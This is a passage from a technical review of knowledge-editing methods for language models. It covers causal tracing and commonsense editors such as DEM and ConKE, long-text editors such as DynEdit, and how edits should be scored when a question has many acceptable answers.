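These scores only roughly measure retention, which is whether the model still accepts the other correct objects after an edit. The prompt asked GPT-3 for "completely unrelated" objects, and for "Furnishings make noise" it returned music, laughter, light, heat and colour. Most such statements are false, so the score largely reflects whether the model still rejects wrong objects, and it also counts unchanged errors as successes. A more direct test would take true statements with the same subject and verb, such as "Soil absorbs water", that the model accepts before the edit, and count how many it still accepts afterwards. The loss would probably be greatest when an edit changes a verdict from True to False, because an edit that spreads too far would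 then make the model reject correct objects.

### Do the edits affect reasoning?

The probe set also includes pairs of sentences that explain each correct verdict. For "Sunglasses block sun", the pair is "Sunglasses have dark lenses" and "Dark lenses reduce light that enters eyes". All these sentences are meant to be true, and the score is the percentage that the model labels true.

| GPT-2 XL | PEP3k | 20Q |
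|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 31.13 | 39.38 |
| Subject edit | 35.85 | 37.93 |
| Verb edit | 31.13 | 37.80 |
| Object edit | 34.72 | 41.90 |

No edit raised the score by as much as 5 points, and two lowered it. It isn't clear that a good edit should raise the score, though, because the sentences state reasons for the verdict, and someone can learn that sunglasses block the sun without learning why. A better test of reasoning would use sentences that state the verdict's consequences.

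The first row of the table shows that, before any editing, the fine-tuned model rejected well over half of these true sentences, although it judged about three quarters of the ordinary test statements correctly. The probe set favours topics on which the model makes mistakes, which explains some of the difference. The rest may be due to form, since many of the explanations are longer and less regular than the subject-verb-object statements in the fine-tuning data. If so, the model's ability to judge statements depends on how closely their format matches that data.

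### Commonsense or a learned format?

Gupta and colleagues take their results as evidence that commonsense judgements depend on localized, editable parameters, and there is a good case for this. The fine-tuned model was right about 77% of the PEP3k statements it had not trained on. It probably could not have learned enough about soil, trees and paintballs from 1,225 training statements alone, so its judgements must draw on something from pretraining, unless the datasets contain shortcuts, such as verbs that occur mostly in implausible statements. The early site also appeared in both models and both datasets, and the edits worked much better than fine-tuning.

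The true-or-false format limits what this result shows about questions with many answers. Each statement has one correct answer, which is one token long, so the study avoids the problem of multiple answers and leaves the methods' single-answer assumption in place. The format does have advantages, because a model can accept rice, bread and meat as things people eat, and nobody needs a complete list of foods. But somebody has to supply each candidate, and the model's judgements don't show which foods it would produce without being given candidates, or how it divides its probability among them.

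Changing the model's judgement of a statement might not change what it writes, either. After an edit that makes it judge "People eat gravel" False, the model could be just as likely as before to complete "People eat" with "gravel". The edit's target is the word "False" after the complete statement, and the loss does not include the probability of "gravel" as a continuation. Gupta and colleagues did not test completions.

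The localized pattern appeared only after fine-tuning. The knowledge may have already been in the early layers, and fine-tuning gave the model a way to report it. Or fine-tuning may have built a new route from the words of a statement to a label, and the trace shows that route.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives some reason to take the difference seriously. Its experiments train small models on facts written as statements, then test them on the same facts in list form. In one case, copying internal states at the country's name into the list prompt never produced the answer. Copying the state at the position where the answer should begin produced it about 95% of the time in the early layers, and worked nearly as well when the copied state came from a statement about a different fact. The fact was available all along, but the list prompt lacked a signal about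 the kind of answer to give. GPT-2 XL's 51.30% could be the same sort of failure, though making a true-or-false judgement is a bigger change of task than moving from a sentence to a list.

Gupta and colleagues also traced the model after editing, adding noise to the verb in statements whose verdicts a repair had corrected. The highest average effect at the last verb token was 0.200 in the model repaired by fine-tuning and 0.468 in the model with verb edits, which they see as confirming the link between tracing and editing. But an edit at the verb works by making the hidden state there produce the right verdict. Noise on the verb disrupts that state, and restoring it brings the verdict back. The effect there would be high wherever the original knowledge was, so the trace mainly confirms that the edit acts where it was made.

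### Later work on newer models

Gupta and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-2 XL because their computing resources were limited, and they called larger models a natural next step. Nobody seems to have repeated the true-or-false tracing on a newer model. Later studies of commonsense editing have used newer models, but with other kinds of test.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ConKE*, edited Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and two other models with ROME, MEMIT and GRACE, which stores changes outside the original weights. The models completed a description of an event in free text, and a separate model, VERA, scored the result for plausibility. A score above 0.5 counted as plausible. Because the scoring was separate, the edited model could give any acceptable answer. Edited models produced more plausible statements than unedited ones, according to both VERA's scores and two human experts.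 The study includes no causal tracing, so it doesn't show whether the early site exists in these models.

MEMIT-CSK has been tested only on GPT-2 models. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) compared it with four other editors on 50 edits about household objects, but ran it on GPT-2 XL and the others on a Llama 3 model. MEMIT-CSK scored 0.87 for edit success, against 0.90 for plain MEMIT and 0.93 for AlphaEdit, a newer editor designed to protect existing knowledge. Because the models differ, these scores can't be used to rank MEMIT-CSK against the others. The locality scores are also hard to interpret, because the unedited model scores 0 when an unchanged model should get a perfect score.

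Reddy and Kuo's test is multiple choice, which again gives a one-letter answer but is stricter than True or False. One edit teaches the model that a butter knife is for tightening screws. The question "What do I use my butter knife for?" then comes with five options, including the old use, spreading, which now counts as wrong. A household that keeps a butter knife in the toolbox may well have others in the kitchen, so both uses could be correct. After a single edit, the model often left some probability on the old use. Reddy and Kuo treat this as uncertainty that the edit introduced, but the model could equally have retained a correct answer.

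## What happens when the answer is an open-ended phrase?

True-or-false and multiple-choice tests reduce every answer to a word or a letter, but people usually want a model to write the answer itself. Many different phrases could complete the prompt "PersonX is about to get married; as a result, PersonX wants to". Several research groups have edited models using answers like these. Their methods no longer need the answer to be a single token, but they still train each edit on one correct answer, and most also test it on one.

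### Events with many endings

The wedding example comes from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, collected 877,108 inferences about 24,313 common events. For each event they asked crowd workers questions such as what PersonX would want to do next. Up to three workers answered each question, with up to four answers each, so one question could have twelve answers. These are some of the answers for the wedding:

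| Question about "PersonX about to get married" | Answers in ATOMIC |
|---|---|
| What does PersonX want as a result? | live happily ever after; be happily married; go on a honeymoon; start a family |
| What did PersonX need to do before? | meet someone; get engaged; really like them |
| What is PersonX like? | excited; anxious; nervous; brave |

Each of ATOMIC's answers is likely in some situations, and the answers can be alternatives to one another. Sap and colleagues describe them as a distribution over likely inferences, and give the example that someone who drinks coffee probably brewed it or bought it. The cities of a country are a different kind of answer set, because Paris and Lyon are both always in France.

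Sap and colleagues allowed for several valid answers when they tested models on ATOMIC. They compared each of a model's ten most likely answers with all the answers crowdworkers had given, and also asked people to mark which of the ten were valid.

Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) expanded the database to 1.33 million triples under 23 relations in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*. The relations cover social interaction (what someone wants or feels), physical things (what bread is used for) and events (what could prevent something from happening). They tested models on events that were not in the training data, and human raters accepted any ending that was at least sometimes true. The raters accepted 36.6% of GPT-2 XL's endings before it was trained on the database and 72.5% afterward.

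The test events were new, so the model's knowledge of them must have come largely from pretraining. Hwang and colleagues therefore suggest that the extra training may teach a model to express knowledge it already encodes. If so, a model that writes poor endings may still have the knowledge needed to write good ones.

Their results also show that open-ended answers can be acceptable without closely matching fixed references. Raters accepted GPT-3's endings about as often as those of the trained GPT-2 XL (73.0% against 72.5%). But on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, GPT-3 scored 0.255 and the trained GPT-2 XL scored 0.485. Training on ATOMIC had taught GPT-2 XL to write the kind of phrase that crowd workers write, which raised its overlap with the references.

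### An editing benchmark with one ending per event

Huang, Wang and colleagues turned ATOMIC into an editing benchmark, CKEBench, for their paper *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*. It has 15,600 items, each with a prompt and a target ending, and covers all 23 relations. They rewrote each relation in ordinary words, so the relation for what PersonX wants became "as a result, PersonX wants to".

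In the wedding example, the target is "live happily ever after". The item omits the honeymoon and the family, which ATOMIC lists as equally good answers. A full record in the paper's appendix also has a single target. CKEBench therefore allows answers longer than one token but still gives each item a single answer, although its source, ATOMIC, provides several.

The targets may also be shorter than reported. Huang and colleagues give average lengths of 72 tokens for the prompts and 16 for the targets. But the wedding prompt has 11 words and its target has four, and phrases in the original ATOMIC average 2.7 words. The averages would make more sense as character counts, since the wedding prompt has 59 characters and its target has 23. If they are character counts, most of the "free text" in CKEBench consists of phrases of three or four words.

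### Tracing by similarity instead of probability

To find where a model stores such knowledge, Huang and colleagues adapted causal tracing. Their version has the usual clean, corrupted and restored runs, with noise on the whole description of the event. They changed the score. In the restored run the model writes an ending, and GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-8B each rate how similar it is to the target. The score for restoring layer $l$ is the average of the two ratings:

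$$P_l = \frac{S_1^{\,l} + S_2^{\,l}}{2}$$

They give the length of the targets as the reason, saying that the probability of a target with several tokens cannot be obtained directly. However, that probability is just the joint probability of the tokens, and the loss in their own editor uses its logarithm. A four-token ending whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a joint probability of about 0.06, which is small but easy to measure. Using the joint probability would have kept the traces comparable with those of single-token facts.

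They ran the method in three ways:

1. They compared heat maps for one fact ("Beats Music is owned by", with the answer Apple) and one ATOMIC event.
2. They replaced "PersonX" with various people's names and looked for the layers that mattered every time, to separate the commonsense from anything specific to a person.
3. They traced 100 items for each of the 23 relations and recorded the three highest-scoring layers for each item.

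The high-scoring MLP layers were mostly early and middle ones, while the high-scoring attention layers were scattered over most of the model. The paper concludes that models store facts in a limited range of MLP layers but spread commonsense knowledge across both MLP and attention layers.

### Is commonsense really dispersed?

The conclusion could be right, but these traces are weak evidence for it. They differ from the 2022 traces in more than the kind of knowledge. The score changed from a probability to a similarity, the answers became phrases, and the noise covered a whole clause instead of a name. A fair comparison would trace a large sample of facts with the similarity score too. The heat maps compare only one fact with one event, and the 2,300-item experiment includes no facts.

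A second weakness is that the models seldom produced the target. Unedited GPT-J scored only 14.5 out of 100 for similarity to the targets, and LLaMA-2-7B scored 18.7. Meng and colleagues filtered such cases out of their traces, but Huang and colleagues describe no filter. Restoring a clean state can't be expected to bring back a target that the clean run doesn't produce.

A trace can be blank even when the model knows a lot about weddings. Suppose the model's clean answer is "go on a honeymoon", noise changes it to "buy a car", and restoring one state brings the honeymoon back. Restoring that state repairs all the damage, but the state's score stays low because neither answer is much like the target, "live happily ever after". A score based on written text also misses changes that don't alter the text. Restoring a state might raise the target's probability from 1% to 30%, but if another ending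 has 35%, the model still writes that one.

When the real effects are this hard to detect, small variations in the ratings decide which layers rank highest. Recording the top three layers for each item then produces a scattered map even if no layer matters, because every item still has a top three. In a 32-layer model with purely random scores, each layer would be in the top three for about 9% of the items. The attention results look rather like this. The MLP results instead favour the early and middle layers, but that is also roughly where the paper places facts.

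#### Two readings of the same number

Huang and colleagues checked their traces with a different experiment on 1,150 facts and 1,150 commonsense items. For each MLP and attention layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states going in and coming out, and the overlap between the 50 most likely tokens decoded from each.

The paper gives two opposite rules for interpreting these similarities, so their meaning is unclear. When describing the design, it states that a similarity near zero marks the layers with the greatest impact on the knowledge, but when analyzing the results, it states that such a similarity means the layer is not very helpful for the prediction. The table applies each rule to the reported findings.

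| Finding | If near zero means a large contribution | If near zero means a small contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: well above zero in the middle MLP layers, near zero in the others | Middle MLP layers matter least for facts | Middle MLP layers matter most for facts |
| Commonsense: near zero only in the early and middle MLP layers | These layers matter most for commonsense | These layers matter least for commonsense |
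| Both: near zero in most attention layers | Most attention layers matter for both | Few attention layers matter for either |

The paper's conclusion about commonsense requires the first rule, but its account of facts requires the second, so neither rule supports both. The attention results were similar for the two kinds of knowledge, so under either rule they can't show that commonsense knowledge depends more on attention than factual knowledge does.

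A value near zero may mean very little. In GPT-J, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Many layers could score near zero just because their outputs point in a different direction from their inputs.

Gupta and colleagues found clear early peaks in their fine-tuned models, which is another reason for caution. A useful next experiment would trace a model trained on ATOMIC, like those Hwang and colleagues built, and use whatever acceptable ending the model writes in the clean run as the target, so that the clean run matches the target by construction. If the map were still scattered, the case for dispersion would be much stronger.

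### DEM: choosing the layers for each edit

ROME and MEMIT edit the same layers for every fact. If commonsense is in different places for different items, that makes little sense, so Huang and colleagues built an editor, DEM (Dynamics-aware Editing Method), that chooses the layers anew for each item:

1. Run the prompt through the model and compute the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output at the last token.
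2. Select the three layers whose similarity is closest to zero.
3. Search for changes to the MLP and attention states that make the target ending likely, with a loss like ROME's.
4. Write the changes into the output matrices of both the MLP and the attention block, using MEMIT's formula.

DEM's choice of layers depends only on the prompt, so it would use the same three layers to add "go on a honeymoon" as to add "live happily ever after".

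These GPT-J results are scores out of 100. PMET is a method related to MEMIT that always edits layers 3 to 8 of this model.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| MEND | 29.5 | 22.7 | 31.3 | 14.7 |
| MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 21.8 |
| PMET | 56.8 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 27.9 |
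| DEM | 60.3 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |

DEM leads on all four scores. Its advantage over PMET is modest except in the last column, where it is 13.8 points. The pattern is the same on LLaMA-2-7B, where DEM has a commonsense score of 43.4 and PMET has 27.7.

Efficacy here is GPT-4's rating of how similar the model's output is to the target. MEMIT scored 45.6 on this measure and 98.9% on CounterFact with the same model, but the two scores measure different things.

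The commonsense score measures something narrower than its name suggests. In the printed record, its prompts appear to repeat the edited event with other names in place of PersonX. If so, the score measures whether the new ending generalizes from one person to another. DEM also trains on this kind of variation, because its loss includes prompts with randomly replaced names.

An unedited model should get the best possible locality score because nothing in it has changed, yet GPT-J has the worst one and every editor improves on it. This may be because one of the neighbouring prompts in the printed record, "PersonX breaks the enemy's ___", concerns a different event but has the same ending as the edit. If giving that ending raises the score, an edit that made the model give it to every prompt would appear to have excellent locality.

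None of the four scores measures whether the edited model can still suggest a honeymoon. An edit that only replaced one acceptable answer with another would count as an improvement, as in the biomedical tests by Yi and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues also switched off parts of DEM one at a time:

| Version | Efficacy | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Full DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| Without choosing layers for each item | 57.6 | 31.5 |
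| Editing MLP layers only | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Editing attention layers only | 18.8 | 9.3 |

(The paper gives the fall in the commonsense score without attention edits as 0.6, but the difference between 41.7 and 40.1 is 1.6.)

Choosing the layers for each item seems to help, especially on the commonsense score. Editing attention adds little, and editing it alone leaves GPT-J close to its unedited scores of 14.5 and 7.2. The paper calls attention layers crucial for editing commonsense because of a 1.8-point difference in efficacy, which is hard to accept next to the 41.5 points lost without the MLP edits. Hase and colleagues found that the success of an edit is a poor guide to where a model stores something, so neither the small effect of editing attention nor DEM's good scores settle whether attention layers store commonsense.

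### ConKE: editing concepts as well as events

An editor could make up for a narrow target by also editing related events. Zhang and colleagues built *ConKE* around this idea. Its full pipeline has four steps:

1. Give the model an event from AbstractATOMIC, a dataset based on ATOMIC, and let it write a relation and an ending.
2. Score the statement with VERA. Anything below the plausibility threshold of 0.5 goes forward for editing.
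3. Have GPT-4o replace the details of the triple with more general concepts, then fill these in with new details. This produced about 160,000 triples.
4. Write the triples into the model with MEMIT, ROME or GRACE.

In an invented example, GPT-4o might generalize "PersonX is about to get married" to "PersonX is about to reach a milestone" and then produce "PersonX is about to graduate". The ending "celebrate with family" fits all three, but "go on a honeymoon" doesn't fit graduation, so the method relies on GPT-4o to detect when an ending no longer applies.

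Zhang and colleagues then tested the edited models on events they had left out of the editing set. MEMIT and GRACE gave the highest share of plausible statements. With MEMIT, leaving out the third step lowered the average VERA score. The best edited model also improved on five question-answering benchmarks, with the largest gains on aNLI (which asks for the best explanation of two observations) and SocialIQA (questions about social situations). The paper shows the size of these gains only in charts.

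The third step makes the edits more abstract but also adds more of them, so the comparison without it doesn't show which change caused the improvement. Comparing ConKE with a version that adds the same number of concrete triples instead would show whether the abstraction matters.

VERA selects the statements to edit and also scores the outcome. Two experts mostly agreed with it on a sample of 200 generations, but they only saw statements that VERA had already passed. They could catch implausible statements that it let through, but not good ones that it rejected.

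VERA could rate a honeymoon, a family and a happy life all as plausible endings, but ROME and MEMIT still raise the probability of one ending per triple. The score counts plausible statements and ignores their variety, so a model that answered "live happily ever after" every time would score as well as one that used all four endings in ATOMIC. Puri and colleagues found the same weakness in rewards given for any correct answer.

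A more basic difficulty, described in the paper's limitations section, is that commonsense has no stable ground truth because it depends on context and culture. Whether a newly married couple wants a honeymoon depends partly on where and how they live, so no list of acceptable endings would be right for every reader.

### Editors for whole passages

The longest targets come from work on unstructured knowledge editing. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) defines the request as a passage of free text that contains one or more new facts. The passage has no labelled subject, relation or object. Recent editors for this task include μKE, AnyEdit++ and *ManiEdit* (2026).

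MEMIT does poorly on passages because it searches for one vector, at one position, that will produce the entire text. AnyEdit, an editor from 2025, divides the text into chunks of 40 or 50 tokens. It finds a vector for the first chunk at the end of the prompt, then one for the second chunk at the end of the first, and so on. UnKE, from 2024, instead updates all the weights in a single layer.

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DynEdit*, observe that some parts of a passage are harder to edit than others. They measure the difficulty of position $t$ by the entropy of the unedited model's prediction there, given the prompt $X$ and the earlier target tokens:

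$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads its probability over more of them. High-entropy tokens were harder to edit, and they were mostly names, nouns, verbs and other words that carry content. DynEdit therefore moves through high-entropy stretches in smaller steps. It also gives each token in the current window a weight of $\omega_t = \omega_0 + \kappa \hat{H}_t$, where $\hat{H}_t$ is the entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out a term that limits the size of the vector $\delta$, the loss is

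$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t} \lambda_t \log \mathbb{P}_\delta\left[y_t \mid X, y_{<t}\right]$$

The coefficient $\lambda_t$ equals $\omega_t$ inside the window and is small for later tokens, and $Z$ is the sum of the coefficients.

Fu and colleagues tested it on several benchmarks, including UnKEBench, which has 1,000 passages with invented content. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with ROUGE-L on narrower sub-questions in the last column. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the target.

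| Editor | BLEU, original question | BLEU, paraphrased question | ROUGE-L, sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 25.57 | 22.88 | 22.56 |
| MEMIT with AnyEdit | 78.92 | 67.96 | 41.67 |
| MEMIT with DynEdit | 91.60 | 80.30 | 46.93 |
| UnKE | 93.56 | 78.09 | 37.87 |
| UnKE with AnyEdit | 99.54 | 72.96 | 38.89 |
| UnKE with DynEdit | 99.19 | 79.94 | 42.70 |

A BLEU score of 99 means the model recites the passage almost word for word, but the sub-question scores are much lower. Some of the gap may come from long replies that contain the right answer among other words. The gap also suggests that a model can learn to recite a text without being able to use each part of it.

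#### Do these editors accept more than one correct text?

The training methods of UnKE, AnyEdit and DynEdit each maximise the likelihood of one target text. The paraphrase tests vary the wording of the question but keep the expected answer the same.

This is less of a problem for invented facts than for commonsense, because the passage determines what is true. But the wording can still vary. One UnKEBench question asks for "some notable achievements" of a cartoonist, and a good reply could choose different achievements from those in the reference answer, or list them in a different order, and so get a low BLEU score. Fu and colleagues also report a similarity score based on sentence embeddings, which is less sensitive to rewording, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) likewise combines BLEU, ROUGE and an embedding-based score. All of these scores compare the output with a single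 reference.

The single-answer assumption is most visible in poetry, one of the five domains in the EditEverything benchmark, along with mathematics, code, news and chemistry. DynEdit raised Llama-3-8B's ROUGE-L on poetry to 95.49, from 69.70 with AnyEdit, so the model learned the reference text closely, but a different and equally good poem would have counted as a failure.

DynEdit's use of entropy could make the single-answer problem worse on commonsense questions. Suppose that after "PersonX wants to", a model gives "live", "be", "go" and "start" a probability of 0.25 each, one for each ending in ATOMIC. The entropy is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A model guessing between four possible birthplaces for someone has the same entropy, but it lacks a fact, so training it harder on the right city makes sense. In the commonsense example all four answers are good, and DynEdit would put extra weight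 on the token that chooses between them, lowering the probability of the other three. Fu and colleagues did not test such questions. They checked for side effects with tests of general knowledge and instruction following, which don't measure whether the model keeps other answers to the edited question.

A passage could contain a whole set of answers, as in "PersonX may want to go on a honeymoon, start a family or live happily ever after." An editor for long text could write that sentence into a model without any change to the editor's loss, but retrieving the answers separately would be difficult. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that after an edit with a text containing several pieces of knowledge, models recall the later pieces less accurately. A model edited with the example sentence might therefore produce "go on a honeymoon" readily, but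 "live happily ever after" only after writing the other two answers. The paper's own editor, COIN, is designed to make each piece of knowledge independent of the text around it, and a test on lists of acceptable answers would show whether it succeeds here too.

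## How should an edit be scored when many answers are acceptable?

When a question has many acceptable answers, an edit needs at least two scores, one for the new answer and one for the answers the model should keep. The usual tests check for a single target, so they can pass an edit that removes every other answer or fail a model for giving a correct answer that the label omits.

### What the usual scores miss

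CounterFact's test compares only the probabilities of the new and old objects. Suppose the edit that changes the Roman Empire's continent from Europe to Africa raises Africa's probability to 0.95 and lowers Europe's to 0.01 and Asia's to almost zero. The edit passes because Africa is now more probable than Europe, and Asia's probability doesn't affect the result. An edit that left Africa at 0.02 and Europe at 0.01 would also pass, although the model would hardly ever answer Africa.

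The stricter score, which requires the target to be the model's top answer, is still in use. *MuEdit* (2026), a method for editing knowledge from several domains, reports the share of edits that meet this requirement. If the label is Lyon, a model that names Marseille as a French city scores zero. The locality score in *MuEdit* has the same fault, because it also requires one particular top answer. If an unrelated edit makes the model switch from Paris to Nice, the score records damage where there may be none. (Confusingly, the paper calls its efficacy score "specificity", which is the ROME paper's name for locality.)

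Many tests also supply part of the answer. In teacher forcing, the tester feeds the model the target's earlier tokens and checks whether it predicts the next one. Suppose the question asks for a city in California, the target is "San Francisco", and each word is one token. The edited model assigns the highest probability to "Los" as the first word, so it misses the first token. The test then supplies "San", the model predicts "Francisco", and the edit scores 50%. Without the supplied token, the model would have written "Los Angeles", and the score doesn't show that this answer is correct or that it differs from the edit's target.

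### Letting the model write freely

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such help inflates published results. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing.

They scored the edits in two ways. The usual evaluation repeats the edit prompt, supplies the target's tokens, cuts the output off at the target's length and counts matching tokens. Their realistic evaluation adds a task instruction, lets the model write until it stops naturally, and uses another language model to judge whether the reply is right.

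On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editors averaged 38.5% in the realistic evaluation, while earlier studies had reported about 96%. GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which both store edits in added memory, lower that average. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT scored 55.2%, so the average understates their performance.

To find the cause of the drop, Yang and colleagues varied parts of the evaluation on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. The table shows their results, in percent, without a task instruction. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

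| Evaluation | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target tokens supplied, output cut to target length, matching tokens counted | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Model writes its own tokens | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the reply | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| Model writes until a natural stop | 47.8 | 46.1 |

Yang and colleagues name teacher forcing as one of the two main causes of inflated scores, but for these editors it adds only 2 to 4 points, or 8 to 12 with a task instruction. Cutting off the output adds almost 48 points for ROME and more than 42 for MEMIT, though only about 20 for each with an instruction.

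When the models could keep writing, they often gave the target and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. One model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over.

When a question has several correct answers, the extra text in a reply may also be correct. If the target is Lyon and the model writes "Lyon, Marseille and Nice", it has kept two of its other answers. The judge in this study receives only the question, the reply and one target, so its verdict on Marseille and Nice depends on whatever knowledge the judge has. The same problem can affect the choice of questions to edit, since a correct answer missing from the label would look like a mistake.

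### Different scores, different winners

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested whether the choice of score changes which editor looks best. They drew 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and applied 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Besides MEMIT and LoRA, they tested an editor that puts all the new facts in the prompt and another that retrieves only the four most relevant ones. These are GPT-J's results on CounterFact, in percent:

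| Score | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct object more probable than the alternative | 79.4 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Share of target tokens that are the top choice | 39.1 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Target appears in 20 generated tokens | 51.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT wins clearly on the two-object comparison, which is the score that its developers use for CounterFact. It comes last of the four editors on top tokens and third on generated text. (Pohl and colleagues write that it came last on both, but LoRA did worse on generated text.)

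On RippleEdits, unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% on generated text, higher than any of the edited versions. The benchmark includes questions about knowledge that should survive an edit, and the unedited model gets all of these right by design. An average over all the questions can therefore be higher for the unedited model than for a usefully edited one. Reporting added and retained answers separately, as *COMPKE* does, avoids this problem.

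Searching generated text for a target string also produces errors. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and then gave Rome as his birthplace, which was counted as correct. In the 200 examples that Pohl and colleagues checked by hand, the search rarely missed a correct answer, but false matches became more common when the text was longer than about 30 tokens.

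A longer list of acceptable answers makes a false match more likely. If each name has a 2% chance of appearing in a text for an unrelated reason, independently of the others, a list of six names will produce a false match in 11% of texts, and a list of twenty in 33%. Retention scores based on string search therefore tend to be too high for questions with many answers.

### Answers the model should reject

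Some edits should also remove an answer, and no edit should make false answers more likely. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by adding "not" to the prompt. In its example, an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with anything except English.

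They tested nine editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. They also asked the models whether complete statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. The table gives MEMIT's results in percent.

| Dataset | Llama gives target | Llama gives target after "not" | Qwen gives target | Qwen judges statement correctly |
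|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 14.9 |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 58.0 | 13.6 |

The paper claims that all nine editors collapse under negation on all four datasets. But WikiCounterFact is an exception on Llama, where no editor produced the target after "not" in more than 10% of cases.

The high scores on the other datasets make sense given how these editors work. The key depends only on the text up to the subject's last token, and "not" comes after that token, so the edit adds the same vector whether or not the prompt contains "not". But the main results include no unedited models, so they don't show how much of the failure comes from editing rather than from a general weakness with negation.

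The true-or-false results are mostly below the 50% that guessing would produce. Qwen often wrote the new answer when completing a prompt but judged a full statement of the same answer false, perhaps because its old knowledge still determined the verdict. Gupta and colleagues edited verdicts and did not test completions. Liu and colleagues edited completions and found that verdicts often did not change to match. A test should therefore check both completions and verdicts.

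### Correct answers that disagree with each other

Sampling a model repeatedly shows which answers it gives, but agreement between the samples is a misleading sign of quality when several answers are right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) showed this with unedited models in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. They asked for a non-prescription headache drug 20 times and got 18 correct replies, 6 naming acetaminophen and 12 naming ibuprofen. If confidence is the share of samples that give the same answer, confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3, although 90% of the replies were right.

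Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two years, so a wider range of years gives more correct answers without changing the kind of question. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in percent:

| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
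| Confidence from agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its own answer | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

As the number of correct answers increased, accuracy rose and agreement fell. Agreement fell by 15.4 points in this model but by 5.6 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the correct answers and so alternate among more of them.

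A tester who treats falling agreement as damage would penalise an edit that successfully adds an answer and reward an edit that reduces four answers to one.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead. On the full mixture of questions, this separated correct from incorrect replies slightly better than agreement did, with an AUROC (the chance that a correct reply gets higher confidence than an incorrect one) of 76.7% compared with 75.3%. The sum also includes wrong answers, so it can't show which correct answers an edit has preserved.

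That requires a complete list, which takes a lot of work to make. For MACE, automatic filters discarded 92.4% of the collected data, and ten experts then checked the rest and removed another 19% of the subjects. Without a complete list, a test will count some correct answers as errors, which is why Zhang and colleagues left such questions out.

### A test for one-to-many edits

Testers need to state the intended change first, because the same reply can be right after one edit and wrong after another. If a model is asked for the profession of Prince's sibling and gives Tyka Nelson's, the answer is wrong when the edit was meant to replace her, as in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, but still correct when the edit was meant to add another sibling, as Cohen and colleagues intended. None of the four RippleEdits criteria in *The Anatomy of an Edit* would detect that the model had stopped treating her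 as his sibling. Even relation specificity only checks facts under other relations, such as who Prince's mother is.

As in *COMPKE*, the intended change consists of answers to add, keep and remove. Let $A$ be the set of answers to add and $K$ the set to keep. A tester can then ask for one answer many times before and after the edit, with the same prompt and sampling settings. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the sets of different answers that appear before and after. Four measures cover the change:

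- Uptake is the share of samples after the edit that give an answer in $A$. If $A$ has several members, the tester should also count how many of them appear.
- Retention is $|K \cap S_0 \cap S_1| / |K \cap S_0|$, the share of the answers to keep that appeared before the edit and still appear after it.
- Rejection is the share of samples after the edit that avoid both the removed answers and answers that were never correct.
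- Spread is the effective number of correct answers, $1/\sum_j q_j^2$, where $q_j$ is the share of the correct samples that give answer $j$. Four equally common answers have a spread of 4, and a single answer has a spread of 1.

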